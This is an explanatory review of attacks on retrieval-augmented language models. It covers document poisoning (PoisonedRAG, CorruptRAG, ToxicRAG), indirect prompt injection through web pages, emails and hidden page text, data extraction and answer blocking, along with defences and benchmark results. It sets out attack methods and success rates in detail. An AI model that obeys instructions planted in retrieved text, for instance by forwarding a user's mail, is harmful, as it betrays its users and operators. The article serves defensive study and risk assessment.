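# Which attacks most reduce the safety of retrieval-augmented language models, and why

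## How retrieval works and what an attacker can do with it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a set-up in which a search step finds documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write its answer. Without retrieval, a model has only what it learned in training, which ends at some date and does not include a company's private files. With retrieval, an operator can add or correct a document and the next answer can draw on it, without retraining. Companies use RAG for customer service, for searching internal files, and to assist doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Chatbots that search the web before they answer work the same way. Retrieval also makes a system less safe, because anyone who can place a document where the search step will find it can influence what other people read, and anyone who can ask the system questions can try to extract documents that its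 owner meant to keep private.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a shop's website, "How long do I have to return shoes?" *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the phase that answers such questions from an indexing phase, which runs in advance. During indexing, software cuts the shop's help pages and policies into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The chunks and their vectors make up the document store. Operators usually tune chunk length on a small set of trial questions (*Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Some systems index the words of a chunk instead of its meaning, or use both.

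When the question comes in, the retriever converts it into a vector too, scores the stored chunks by how closely their vectors match it, and returns the k best, called the top-k, where k is often five. The software then combines the operator's standing instructions, the five chunks and the question into one prompt. The language model, called the generator, reads that prompt and writes "You have 30 days."

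A survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, puts the two steps into two formulas, given here in slightly simpler notation:

R(q, D) = Top-k { sim(E(q), E(d)) : d in D }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

In the first formula, q is the question, D is the document store and d is a text in D. E is the encoder that turns a text into a vector. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring texts, and R(q, D) is the resulting set. In the second formula, P is the operator's instruction prompt, F is the generator and y is the answer.

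The score depends on how much a text resembles the question, so a false text about returning shoes can score as high as the true one. Unless the operator adds a check, the score does not depend on who wrote the text or whether the person asking has a right to see it. F receives the question, the retrieved texts and the operator's instructions as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next token, or fragment of text. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

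### What an attacker can reach

The operator runs the retriever, the generator and the instruction prompt, but does not necessarily control what goes into the store. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of poisoning with a single document, points out that the store may take in text from outside editors, third parties or the organisation's own staff.

An attacker who can add documents to the store needs little else. Tran and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as one who can insert texts into the store but cannot read or delete what is already there. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the planting of false texts in such systems, also assumes that the attacker cannot query the generator. Researchers vary how much the attacker knows about the components. A black-box attacker sees at most the inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters.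 The white-box assumption can be realistic because some products use a retriever that anybody can download, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

Other attackers can only ask questions, without changing the document store. For example, a customer might type a series of odd questions into a shop's assistant, hoping it will output an internal memo. Vetting the people who contribute documents does not stop this attack.

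In a third situation, a user openly asks for something dangerous, and retrieval can make the outcome worse even though every document in the store is genuine and the retriever works as designed. Tran and colleagues cite work in which adding retrieval made models refuse less often and shifted them towards combining outside evidence at the expense of following their own safety rules.

### The harms

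A poisoned document is a text that an attacker places in the store to change the system's answers. The simplest harm it can do is make the system state something false. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes a harmless demonstration. He published an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his claim to be among the best. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that his page was easy to bring to the top of the search results because hardly anyone searches for that subject.

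An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a retrieved text that the model obeys as if its user or operator had given it. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The model complies, even if all the CV's claims about the candidate are true.

An attacker can get private information from the document store in two ways. In an extraction attack, the attacker asks a series of questions designed to make the system reveal the store's contents. For example, a stranger might get a clinic's assistant to repeat a patient's letter. In membership inference, the attacker works out from the system's answers whether a particular document is in the store. This can do harm even if the system reveals none of the document's text. If the store belongs to an addiction clinic, the fact that it holds a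 file on someone is itself private.

Giving dangerous information on request is the one harm that requires no tampering. A user might ask how to produce a toxic gas at home; the retriever brings up ordinary chemistry texts, and the generator combines them into an answer it would have refused to give without them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 works, includes an evaluation in which retrieved context led to unsafe output even though the model and the documents were each safe on their own.

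In an answer-blocking attack, also called jamming or denial of service, a poisoned document makes the system refuse or give an empty answer. For example, a manufacturer might plant a document that makes a consumer assistant refuse every question about a faulty heater. The assistant says nothing untrue, but the user may never learn that there was a warning about the heater.

Xu and colleagues sort attackers' aims by the three traditional goals of computer security. Making the model give false answers or follow the attacker's instructions violates integrity, leaking data violates confidentiality, and blocking answers violates availability. They also class dangerous answers as integrity violations, but these fit only loosely because the people at risk are mostly outsiders who never used the system.

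### From success rates to risk

Most experiments measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. Zou and colleagues reached 97% on a standard question set after adding five texts per targeted question to a store of 2,681,468 clean texts.

Studies define the "intended result" differently, however. For Zou's team, it is a particular wrong answer. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attempts to push products up a shopping assistant's list, and counts a success when the product appears among three recommendations. Attackers' budgets and knowledge also differ, so Xu and colleagues warn against ranking headline rates from different papers.

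Even a carefully measured rate covers only part of the risk. For a poisoned document the whole can be written as a product:

risk = P(enters the store) × P(retrieved, once in the store) × P(followed, once retrieved) × severity

P is a probability, and each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The two middle factors match the two conditions that a planted falsehood must meet, and *ShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defence, separates them in the same way. Leaks have no entry step because the private document is already there, so leakage is the rate at which questions retrieve private passages times the rate at which the generator repeats them. For an open request for dangerous information, the risk depends on the chance of a usable answer and the severity of what someone could do with it.

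The first factor depends mostly on who may write to the store. Zou and colleagues list Wikipedia edits, fake news, malicious websites and, for a company's private store, an insider as possible routes. Exposure varies widely even among systems that search the web. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, graded sources by the content-injection barrier, their term for the practical difficulty of publishing on a site with a given authority. In May 2026, they collected 3,861 answers to questions about American and Japanese political parties. Sites on which users or owners publish freely made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 12.9% on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. The study planted no content, so these figures indicate exposure but not how many attackers would succeed.

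Some attacks that work well when tested on the generator alone fail once retrieval is included. Earlier tests of product promotion gave the doctored product page directly to the generator. Yin and colleagues restored the search step and added a reranker, a second model that re-orders the retriever's candidates before the generator sees them. Averaged over seven attacks on low-ranked products, about a fifth of the doctored pages no longer reached the reranker. The success rate of a standard command telling the model to abandon its task fell from about 44% to about 15%, because the added text made the page a poorer match for the shopper's query. Another attack gained about 4 percentage points because its wording overlapped closely with the query. These results come from one product catalogue and one small model, Qwen3-8B, so the direction of the effect is more likely to hold elsewhere than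 its size. Hu and colleagues found that chunking can also weaken an attack by splitting the planted text, and that a slight rewording of the user's question can halve an attack's effectiveness.

A retrieved text may also have little effect on the answer. According to *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), web-searching assistants often cited sources that are easy to publish on, but their answers tended to reflect those sources poorly. A study that counts only citations will therefore overstate the attacker's influence.

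The severity of an attack depends on what the system can do with its output. An assistant that only writes text can mislead a reader. For assistants that can also call tools, such as a mail program or a payment service, David C advises operators to assume an attacker could do as much harm as if they had direct access to those tools.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory reports a 90% attack success rate (all numbers in this example are invented). The researchers put the poisoned document into the store themselves and asked the question in exactly the words the document was written to match, so the retriever always found it, and the generator followed it 90% of the time. Two companies read the result. One runs a staff handbook whose two editors check each other's changes. The other runs a purchasing assistant that searches the open web and can place orders. At both companies, people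 phrase questions in their own way, and the retriever finds the planted text half the time.

| Invented figures | Laboratory | Staff handbook | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the store | 1 (by design) | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Retrieved, once in the store | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Followed, once retrieved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.36 |
| Loss if it succeeds | not measured | €20 | €5,000 |
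| Expected loss | not measured | €0.09 | €1,800 |

The expected loss from one attempt at planting a text and one question asked afterwards is 20,000 times larger for the purchasing assistant. The difference in entry accounts for a factor of 80 and the difference in severity for a factor of 250. The laboratory's 90% reflects neither difference. The average also doesn't show that losses come in clusters, because a planted text gets in once for all users. If a thousand employees ask the question, the text misleads about 450 of them if it got in and none if it didn't.

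Residual exposure is the harm that remains possible after a defence is in place. It is calculated by multiplying the same factors at their new values. The idea follows *residual risk*, which the US standards institute NIST defines as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. Suppose the purchasing company buys a filter that cuts the third factor from 0.9 to 0.09. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the filter stops 90% of attacks that reach the generator, but the expected loss only drops to €180, which is still 2,000 times that of the handbook with no filter. A rule in ordinary software that caps each order at €50 would do better, reducing the loss to €18 even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

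The factors after defence must be those that an adaptive attacker would face, one who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. According to Xu and colleagues, few published defences have been tested this way. People who run or advise on real systems expect some risk from hidden instructions to remain. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem one solves and leaves behind, and David C tells the owners of such systems that no product will remove the risk entirely.

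### Which evidence bears on which factor

Controlled experiments measure the second and third factors well because researchers can repeat a question hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Researchers usually set the first factor to 1 by planting the text themselves, and they seldom measure severity. Evidence on the first factor and severity has to come from scans of the web and reports of what happened to people using a deployed assistant.

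Web scans can show how often people publish pages with embedded instructions for language models, but they don't measure the chance that a determined attacker gets a document into a particular store. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed 12,075 embedded instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Many of these instructions were meant to protect a site's content or detect bots. More than half of the initial keyword matches were false alarms, and Google's scan had the same problem because it kept finding research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Such scans also miss planted falsehoods altogether, because these contain no telltale phrase to search for.

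When Khodayari and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. These rates are far below those of many laboratory attacks. However, the instructions on ordinary web pages mostly reused a few stock templates, while a laboratory attacker tunes the text to the target.

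## Experiments with planted false documents

In the laboratory, an attacker can get a false answer by planting a document that states the falsehood, without including any instructions. The document must rank in the top-k for the target question, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, and then lead the generator to the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. These conditions are the two middle factors of the risk product. The first factor is 1 in all the experiments below because the researchers placed the documents themselves.

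### One text in two parts

The conditions can conflict. No text matches a question better than the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. A convincing false paragraph contains the answer, but genuine texts may outrank it. PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, gives each condition its own piece of text and joins the two:

P = S ⊕ I

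Here P is the poisoned document, and ⊕ means that one piece follows the other. The passage I, about 30 words long, states the false answer as fact. S raises the similarity score. A black-box attacker uses the question's wording as S. A white-box attacker can use the retriever's parameters to find a string that scores even higher, though it often reads as gibberish.

Zou's team had GPT-4 write each passage, then tested it by giving it to a model as its only context. If the model did not produce the false answer, GPT-4 wrote another passage. This took fewer than three attempts on average. The team tested each passage alone because one that works alone should be more likely to work among other texts.

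One test question asked for the most stable mineral at the earth's surface, which is quartz. The planted text mentioned that people usually name quartz, but claimed that diamond is more stable because of its strong atomic structure. GPT-4 answered diamond.

The team also planted each piece alone to test whether both matter. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, the retriever always returned S when it was planted alone, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. With I alone, planted passages took about half of the five retrieved places and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. Joining S and I raised the success rate to 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with I alone. Those questions are long and specific, so a passage that answers one probably repeats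 enough of its words to rank well. A filter that looks for copied questions would miss such a passage.

### Five texts per question

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO (a set of Bing searches). Each question had one short factual answer, and GPT-4 generated a wrong answer for the attacker to target. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million genuine texts respectively. The retriever returned five texts per question, and about 90% or more of them were planted. The 97% on Natural Questions was with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, which gave 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The lowest rate across all eight models and three sets was 88%.

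The rates were between 94% and 100% even in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, because a planted text competes only with the few texts that closely match the same question. Of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, three brought up a planted text and none got a different answer, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

Later work starts from these figures, but several features of the experiment made the attack easier. The user asked each question in exactly the words the attacker had prepared for. The prompt told the model to answer from the supplied texts or say that it did not know. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly, so the attacker was sometimes replacing one wrong answer with another.

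The scoring was also generous, because the software counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The software had counted, for example, an answer in which GPT-4 repeated a planted claim about an alternate universe but then gave the true answer. Success was also lower, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets, against an agent that searched in several steps before answering.

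The number of planted texts gave the attacker the largest advantage. When the team varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, the attack succeeded on Natural Questions 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

### From five texts to one

Planting five documents for every question takes more work and is easier to notice than planting one, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker only one in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They first took 50 Natural Questions items and had a model count how many of the five texts retrieved without an attack supported the correct answer. For most questions the count was below three, so often only one or two retrieved texts would contradict a single false one.

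CorruptRAG plants a text that states the false answer and declares the correct one outdated, which exploits the tendency of language models to favour recent information. One version of the attack uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite that template as ordinary prose. Across three question sets and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), the two versions succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. The black-box form of PoisonedRAG, limited to one planted text, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. CorruptRAG did about as well when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five.

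The attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question. Zhang's team considers this easy because the attacker can ask the system the question beforehand. That is true of a public assistant, but an attacker targeting a company's internal assistant needs either insider access or a question whose answer outsiders can look up.

Instead of simply asserting a false answer, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used documents that tell a story. Each document gives the correct answer as the old one, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly accept the new one. In the paper's example, about who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the false text claims that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected an old mistake in the cast list. With one such document per question, the attack succeeded on 86% to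 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO items. The four generators had 4 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than current commercial models.

Comparison with older attacks suggests that a planted text's rank matters less than its content. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of the questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded at most 46% of the time. On MS MARCO, ToxicRAG's documents reached the top five for no more than 66% of the questions. A success rate above 60% therefore means that the generator's answer followed the planted story almost every time the generator received one of these documents.

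Lu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They did not search the full collections. Their Natural Questions store held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false, and the HotpotQA store held only 200 genuine passages. Searches of such small stores barely test whether planted passages would be retrieved. In a separate trial on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 genuine texts, ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of CorruptRAG's template version. The team ran each configuration once and tested no defences.

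ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest rival attack was between 0 and 11 percentage points. Two of its own runs on Natural Questions, with the same listed model, retriever and settings, differed by 17 points (88% and 71%). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single invented story can work, but weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

### When a reranker checks the candidates

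Many commercial systems use a reranker to re-order the retriever's candidates. It processes the question and each passage together, which takes longer than comparing vectors but measures more precisely whether the passage answers the question. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated the earlier attacks with a reranker added, again planting five texts per question. The retriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five.

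The team had tuned the reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no attacks among them. Before scoring, the software also appended the user's question to every candidate, which cancels the advantage of a text that already contains it. The protection comes from the two measures together, so a reranker may not give the same result if the operator doesn't also append the question.

The table gives success rates on 500 Natural Questions items, with Llama 3 8B as the generator and a small public reranker called MiniLM.

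| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85% | 27% |
| Planted command | 67% | 2% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 92% | 63% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82% | 72% |

The template that worked well against a plain retriever became almost ineffective. It consists of a copied question followed by a stock phrase, which scores well on similarity but makes a poor passage. Yin and colleagues had found a similar result with commands added to product pages.

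The new attack by Yang and colleagues recovers much of the loss by making the planted text a better passage, written like an encyclopedia entry devoted to the question. Rerankers are designed to promote passages that answer the question clearly, so they cannot penalise this quality without also penalising good genuine texts. An attacker who has the reranker's parameters can also raise the passage's score by altering about 1% of its characters. This is plausible in practice because many rerankers are public and an attack tuned on one partly carries over to another. On HotpotQA, moving to a different reranker lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 66%. With one planted document instead of five, the attack still succeeded on 59% of Natural Questions items and 32% of MS MARCO items.

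The attack was weaker in some settings. When the retriever matched words instead of meanings, its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 72% to 49%. The rate was 67% with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, compared with 83% with the 7-billion version. Without any attack, the system answered only 37% of the questions correctly, so the retrieved documents may often have contained little true evidence to counter the false text.

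In these studies, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the set-up. The template version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 89% to 97% of Natural Questions items in tests by Zhang and colleagues. In tests by Lu and colleagues, who used other models and a different scoring method, its success rate was 47% to 58%, and it fell to 3% when a reranker was added.

### Misleading documents about health

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models on medical questions, where wrong answers can cause harm and developers train models to resist misinformation. The 49 questions came from two collections that human assessors had prepared for research on health searches. Of these, 22 were about treatments for COVID-19 and 27 were about other treatments, such as zinc supplements to improve pregnancy. The assessors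 had already marked real web documents as helpful or harmful according to whether they agreed with the medical evidence.

The team added false documents that language models had produced in six ways. Some reworded an existing harmful page, some reversed the facts in a helpful one, and the most effective started from nothing but the question and the wrong conclusion. In the main experiment, each of six models received one document along with the question. There was no search step, so this experiment tests the generation condition alone. The measure is the share of answers that take the medically correct side, so a low figure means that the false document worked. These are the results for GPT-5, when the user asked the question neutrally:

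| Document supplied | COVID-19 | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 82% |
| Helpful web document | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful web document | 80% | 43% |
| False document written from scratch by a model | 31% | 3% |

On the other health questions, all six models fell to 5% or lower with a document of the last kind. The harmful web documents did less damage, but they need no attacker because people had already published them.

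The wording of the question also affected accuracy. The team wrote each question in three forms: one neutral, one that presupposed something consistent with the evidence, and one that presupposed something contrary to it. A user might write that a doctor had recommended the treatment and ask how it works, or that they had heard of it and did not believe in it. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the other health questions correctly when the user's presupposition was right and 67% when it was wrong. With a harmful web document, the figures were 51% and 33%. People who already hold a false belief are therefore more likely to have it confirmed.

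The wording usually made little difference when the evidence was strong in either direction. Across all three forms, GPT-4.1 scored at least 93% with a helpful document and below 5% with the false documents written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that the three forms rank in the same order across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, when GPT-5 was given reworded harmful pages about COVID-19, it scored lower with the correct presupposition (84%) than with the wrong one (91%).

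The study used only 27 questions, so GPT-5's score of 82% without documents has a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 96%. Another language model judged which side each answer took, and the team did not assess whether answers were complete or clear. The differences in results between helpful and false documents are far too large for these problems to explain, but differences of a few points between models may not be meaningful.

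### Why a falsehood is hard to tell from evidence

The usual explanation for these results is that planted false documents are hard for defences to detect. They contain no commands and can read as fluently as genuine ones, and a model that repeats their claims is working normally, since it is meant to answer from the documents it receives.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model screen the retrieved texts for attacks. It caught 95% of planted commands and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine texts. Against CorruptRAG, it caught only 10% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine ones. Another defence, which changed the operator's prompt to guard against injected instructions, cut the success rate of planted commands from 78% to 63%, but the success rate of CorruptRAG's template version stayed at 94%.

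Yang and colleagues compared the fluency of planted and genuine texts using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each successive word. The planted texts scored somewhat higher on average, but the two ranges overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them cleanly. Not every attack produces such fluent text. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses gibberish prefixes that look odd to any human reader.

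The third point is the hardest to address because the model's reliance on the documents it is given can both help and harm it. A helpful document raised GPT-5's accuracy from 82% to 99% on the other health questions, and a false one lowered it to 3%. Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and publishes a page saying that the old rule no longer applies. The assistant should stop giving the old answer immediately. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG imitate this kind of page, and a fake update can be worded just like a real one. To tell them apart, the system needs information from outside the text, such as who wrote it or whether an independent source agrees.

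This explanation is incomplete, because models sometimes answer correctly despite a fluent falsehood in the planted text. In one failed attack described by Zou and colleagues, the question asked for the name of a common ion, and the planted text said that the acetate ion was now called the sulfate ion. GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". Zou's team attributes such failures to the planted text's mention of the correct answer and links them to the model's bias towards what it learned in training. Mentioning the correct answer can't be enough to make an attack fail, because CorruptRAG's template also does so and usually succeeds. Calling the correct answer outdated seems to work better than setting the false claim in an imaginary world.

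In the health study, GPT-4.1 without documents was about as accurate on COVID-19 questions (86%) as on other health questions (89%). With harmful web documents, it took the correct side 70% of the time on COVID-19 but only 38% on the rest. High accuracy without documents was therefore not enough to protect it. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation, which is plausible, though they did not test it. The false documents about COVID-19 may also have been less persuasive, since the two collections contain different texts.

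Conflicting evidence helps too, but not reliably. In another failed PoisonedRAG attack, the generator received one genuine text about the carol "What Child Is This?" along with the planted ones, and GPT-4 named the right author. On average, though, one planted text among five succeeded about half the time, whereas it would almost never succeed if models simply sided with the majority. Part of the reason may be that the other four texts often do not contain the answer, as the count by Zhang and colleagues indicates.

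The health study removes that doubt because it paired one helpful document with one false one. On the other health questions, with the presupposition in the user's favour, GPT-4.1 was right 97% of the time with only the helpful document and 2% of the time with only a false document written from scratch. With both, it was right 39% of the time when the helpful document came first and 45% when it came second. Adding a single false document therefore reduced the model's correct answers by more than half, although a larger share of correct documents restores most of them.

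The newest model tested in these five studies was GPT-5, released in 2025. It resisted harmful web documents slightly better than GPT-4.1 but, on subjects other than COVID-19, did no better against the most effective false ones. These results and the lower attack success rate on the larger Qwen model leave open the possibility that newer models will weigh documents more carefully. But better general knowledge can help only when a model has independent grounds to doubt a document. A model may know that quartz is more stable than diamond, but it can learn a shop's current return period only from the shop's documents.

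## Experiments with hidden instructions and answer-blocking documents

Unlike a planted falsehood, an indirect prompt injection gives the model a different task. If an attacker changes the return period on a page in the shop's document store to 14 days, the assistant will misinform customers about returns. If the attacker instead adds an instruction to recommend another shop, the assistant may follow it when answering any question that retrieves the page, even though every fact on the page is still true. Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, and Xu and colleagues credit them with establishing that attackers can deliver instructions through retrieved text.

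### Why models obey the texts they retrieve

The generator receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, so it can tell instructions from data only by learned cues. The software usually puts markers between the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved texts, and developers train models to treat a command from the operator differently from one on a web page. But the markers are also tokens, so they make the model less likely to obey a web page but cannot prevent it from doing so. A well-written database program, by comparison, sends the query and a customer's name separately, so the database cannot run a command hidden in the name. David C's article takes its title from this difference.

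A model can't ignore every instruction in a retrieved text. The shop's genuine help page tells customers to print a label and pack the shoes in their original box, and the assistant has to pass this on. An assistant that can act may have to carry out such steps itself if the user asks it to follow a document. Whether it should obey depends on who wrote the text and what the user wanted, but an attacker can imitate the wording of a legitimate instruction.

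This also affects which defences can work. Better general knowledge or a second source can expose a false claim about minerals, but a command makes no factual claim for them to contradict. Commands are easier to recognise, however. The screening model in the CorruptRAG tests caught nearly all of them but few of the planted falsehoods.

### What the assistant can do with an instruction

An injection produces a bad answer in a system that only answers questions, but it can do much more damage through an assistant with access to tools. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (a developer's report on safety tests, published with the model) gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to send the attacker the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, it reads the instructions and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages.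 The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to choose a particular victim.

The first factor in the risk product is close to 1 here because almost anyone can send an email, and the severity is the loss of a month's correspondence. Anthropic considers any assistant exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An operator can therefore reduce the harm by removing one of these abilities, for example by letting the assistant read mail but not send it, even if the model is still just as likely to obey hidden instructions.

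### Instructions hidden in web pages

Web pages contain text that software reads but visitors never see, such as image descriptions and labels for screen readers. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and placed instructions in five kinds of text that often survive indexing. Each page had a counterpart without the instruction for comparison. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as generators and measured the share of questions on which the model followed the planted instruction.

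The experiments tested three defences. The first, cleaning, removes hidden and off-screen elements from documents before indexing. The second, normalisation, deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with standard ones. The third requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence and to rewrite any sentence without a citation.

| Location of the instruction | No defence | Cleaning | Normalisation | All three |
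|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Normalisation worked mainly against invisible characters, on which cleaning had almost no effect. Neither had much effect on labels for screen readers, so most of the reduction there must come from the citation rule. Guo and Wei describe using the same prompt throughout, which told the models not to follow instructions in retrieved texts. With that warning as the only defence, the models still followed such instructions about one time in four.

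About half of the failures that remained after defence came from commands in a page's visible text, which a filter that cleans the page has to keep because readers need it. Another 31% involved invisible or look-alike characters inside code samples. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the task the attacker had planted, which made it hardest to judge what the model should have done.

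The defences reduced performance only slightly. Cleaning and normalisation together lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points, and cleaning made responses about 3% slower.

Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real blog posts, product documents and forum pages to see what happens when the attacker adapts. New injections written to get past the defences raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% on the undefended system and from 4.3% to 5.4% on the fully defended one. These attackers did not know the system's exact prompt, and Guo and Wei left better-informed attackers to future work, so the worst-case rate for the fully defended system is probably higher than 5.4%.

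An automatic detector checked whether a model had followed the hidden instructions. Human raters mostly agreed with it, although the published counts for this check add up to 1,400 outputs, not the 1,200 stated in the text. An error of that size could not explain a drop from 25% to 5%. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because all four date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than current commercial ones.

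### Training the model and labelling the text

Besides cleaning retrieved text, developers can train the model on cases in which that text contradicts the operator or the user, and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. Operators can also label retrieved text as data, for example by marking where it begins and ends and telling the model to treat everything in between as material to read. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a technique of this kind, called spotlighting, to isolate untrusted text, along with a detector called Prompt Shields.

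Changing only the prompt has had modest effects. The protective prompt in the CorruptRAG tests lowered the success rate of planted commands by only 15 percentage points, and a quarter of attacks still succeeded against the warning used by Guo and Wei. Neither test involved a recent commercial model, and a model trained to heed such warnings should do so more reliably.

The effect of training is hard to isolate because developers publish results for finished models, which differ from their predecessors in many other ways. The best available evidence comes from comparing successive models on similar tests.

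### Leading models under repeated attack

The success rate of prompt injections depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with strong injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The model must therefore have resisted nearly every attempt in some scenarios and failed after a few in others. Success rates against rival models were as high as 92%.

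Attack success rates on this kind of test have since fallen steeply. Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, developed with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, but the other models may have had some, because Gray Swan tested them through their public interfaces.

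The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, so a model's score depends on which attacks the testers include. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 with 15 attempts. The later system card for Fable 5.1 reports 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The testers had also changed how the system handled blocked requests, which may have affected the rate.

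Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, and also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better injections by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. The table gives results for Fable 5.1 with and without Anthropic's safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that check tool output and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. The browser test used pre-written attacks instead of Shade, and its safeguards included a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

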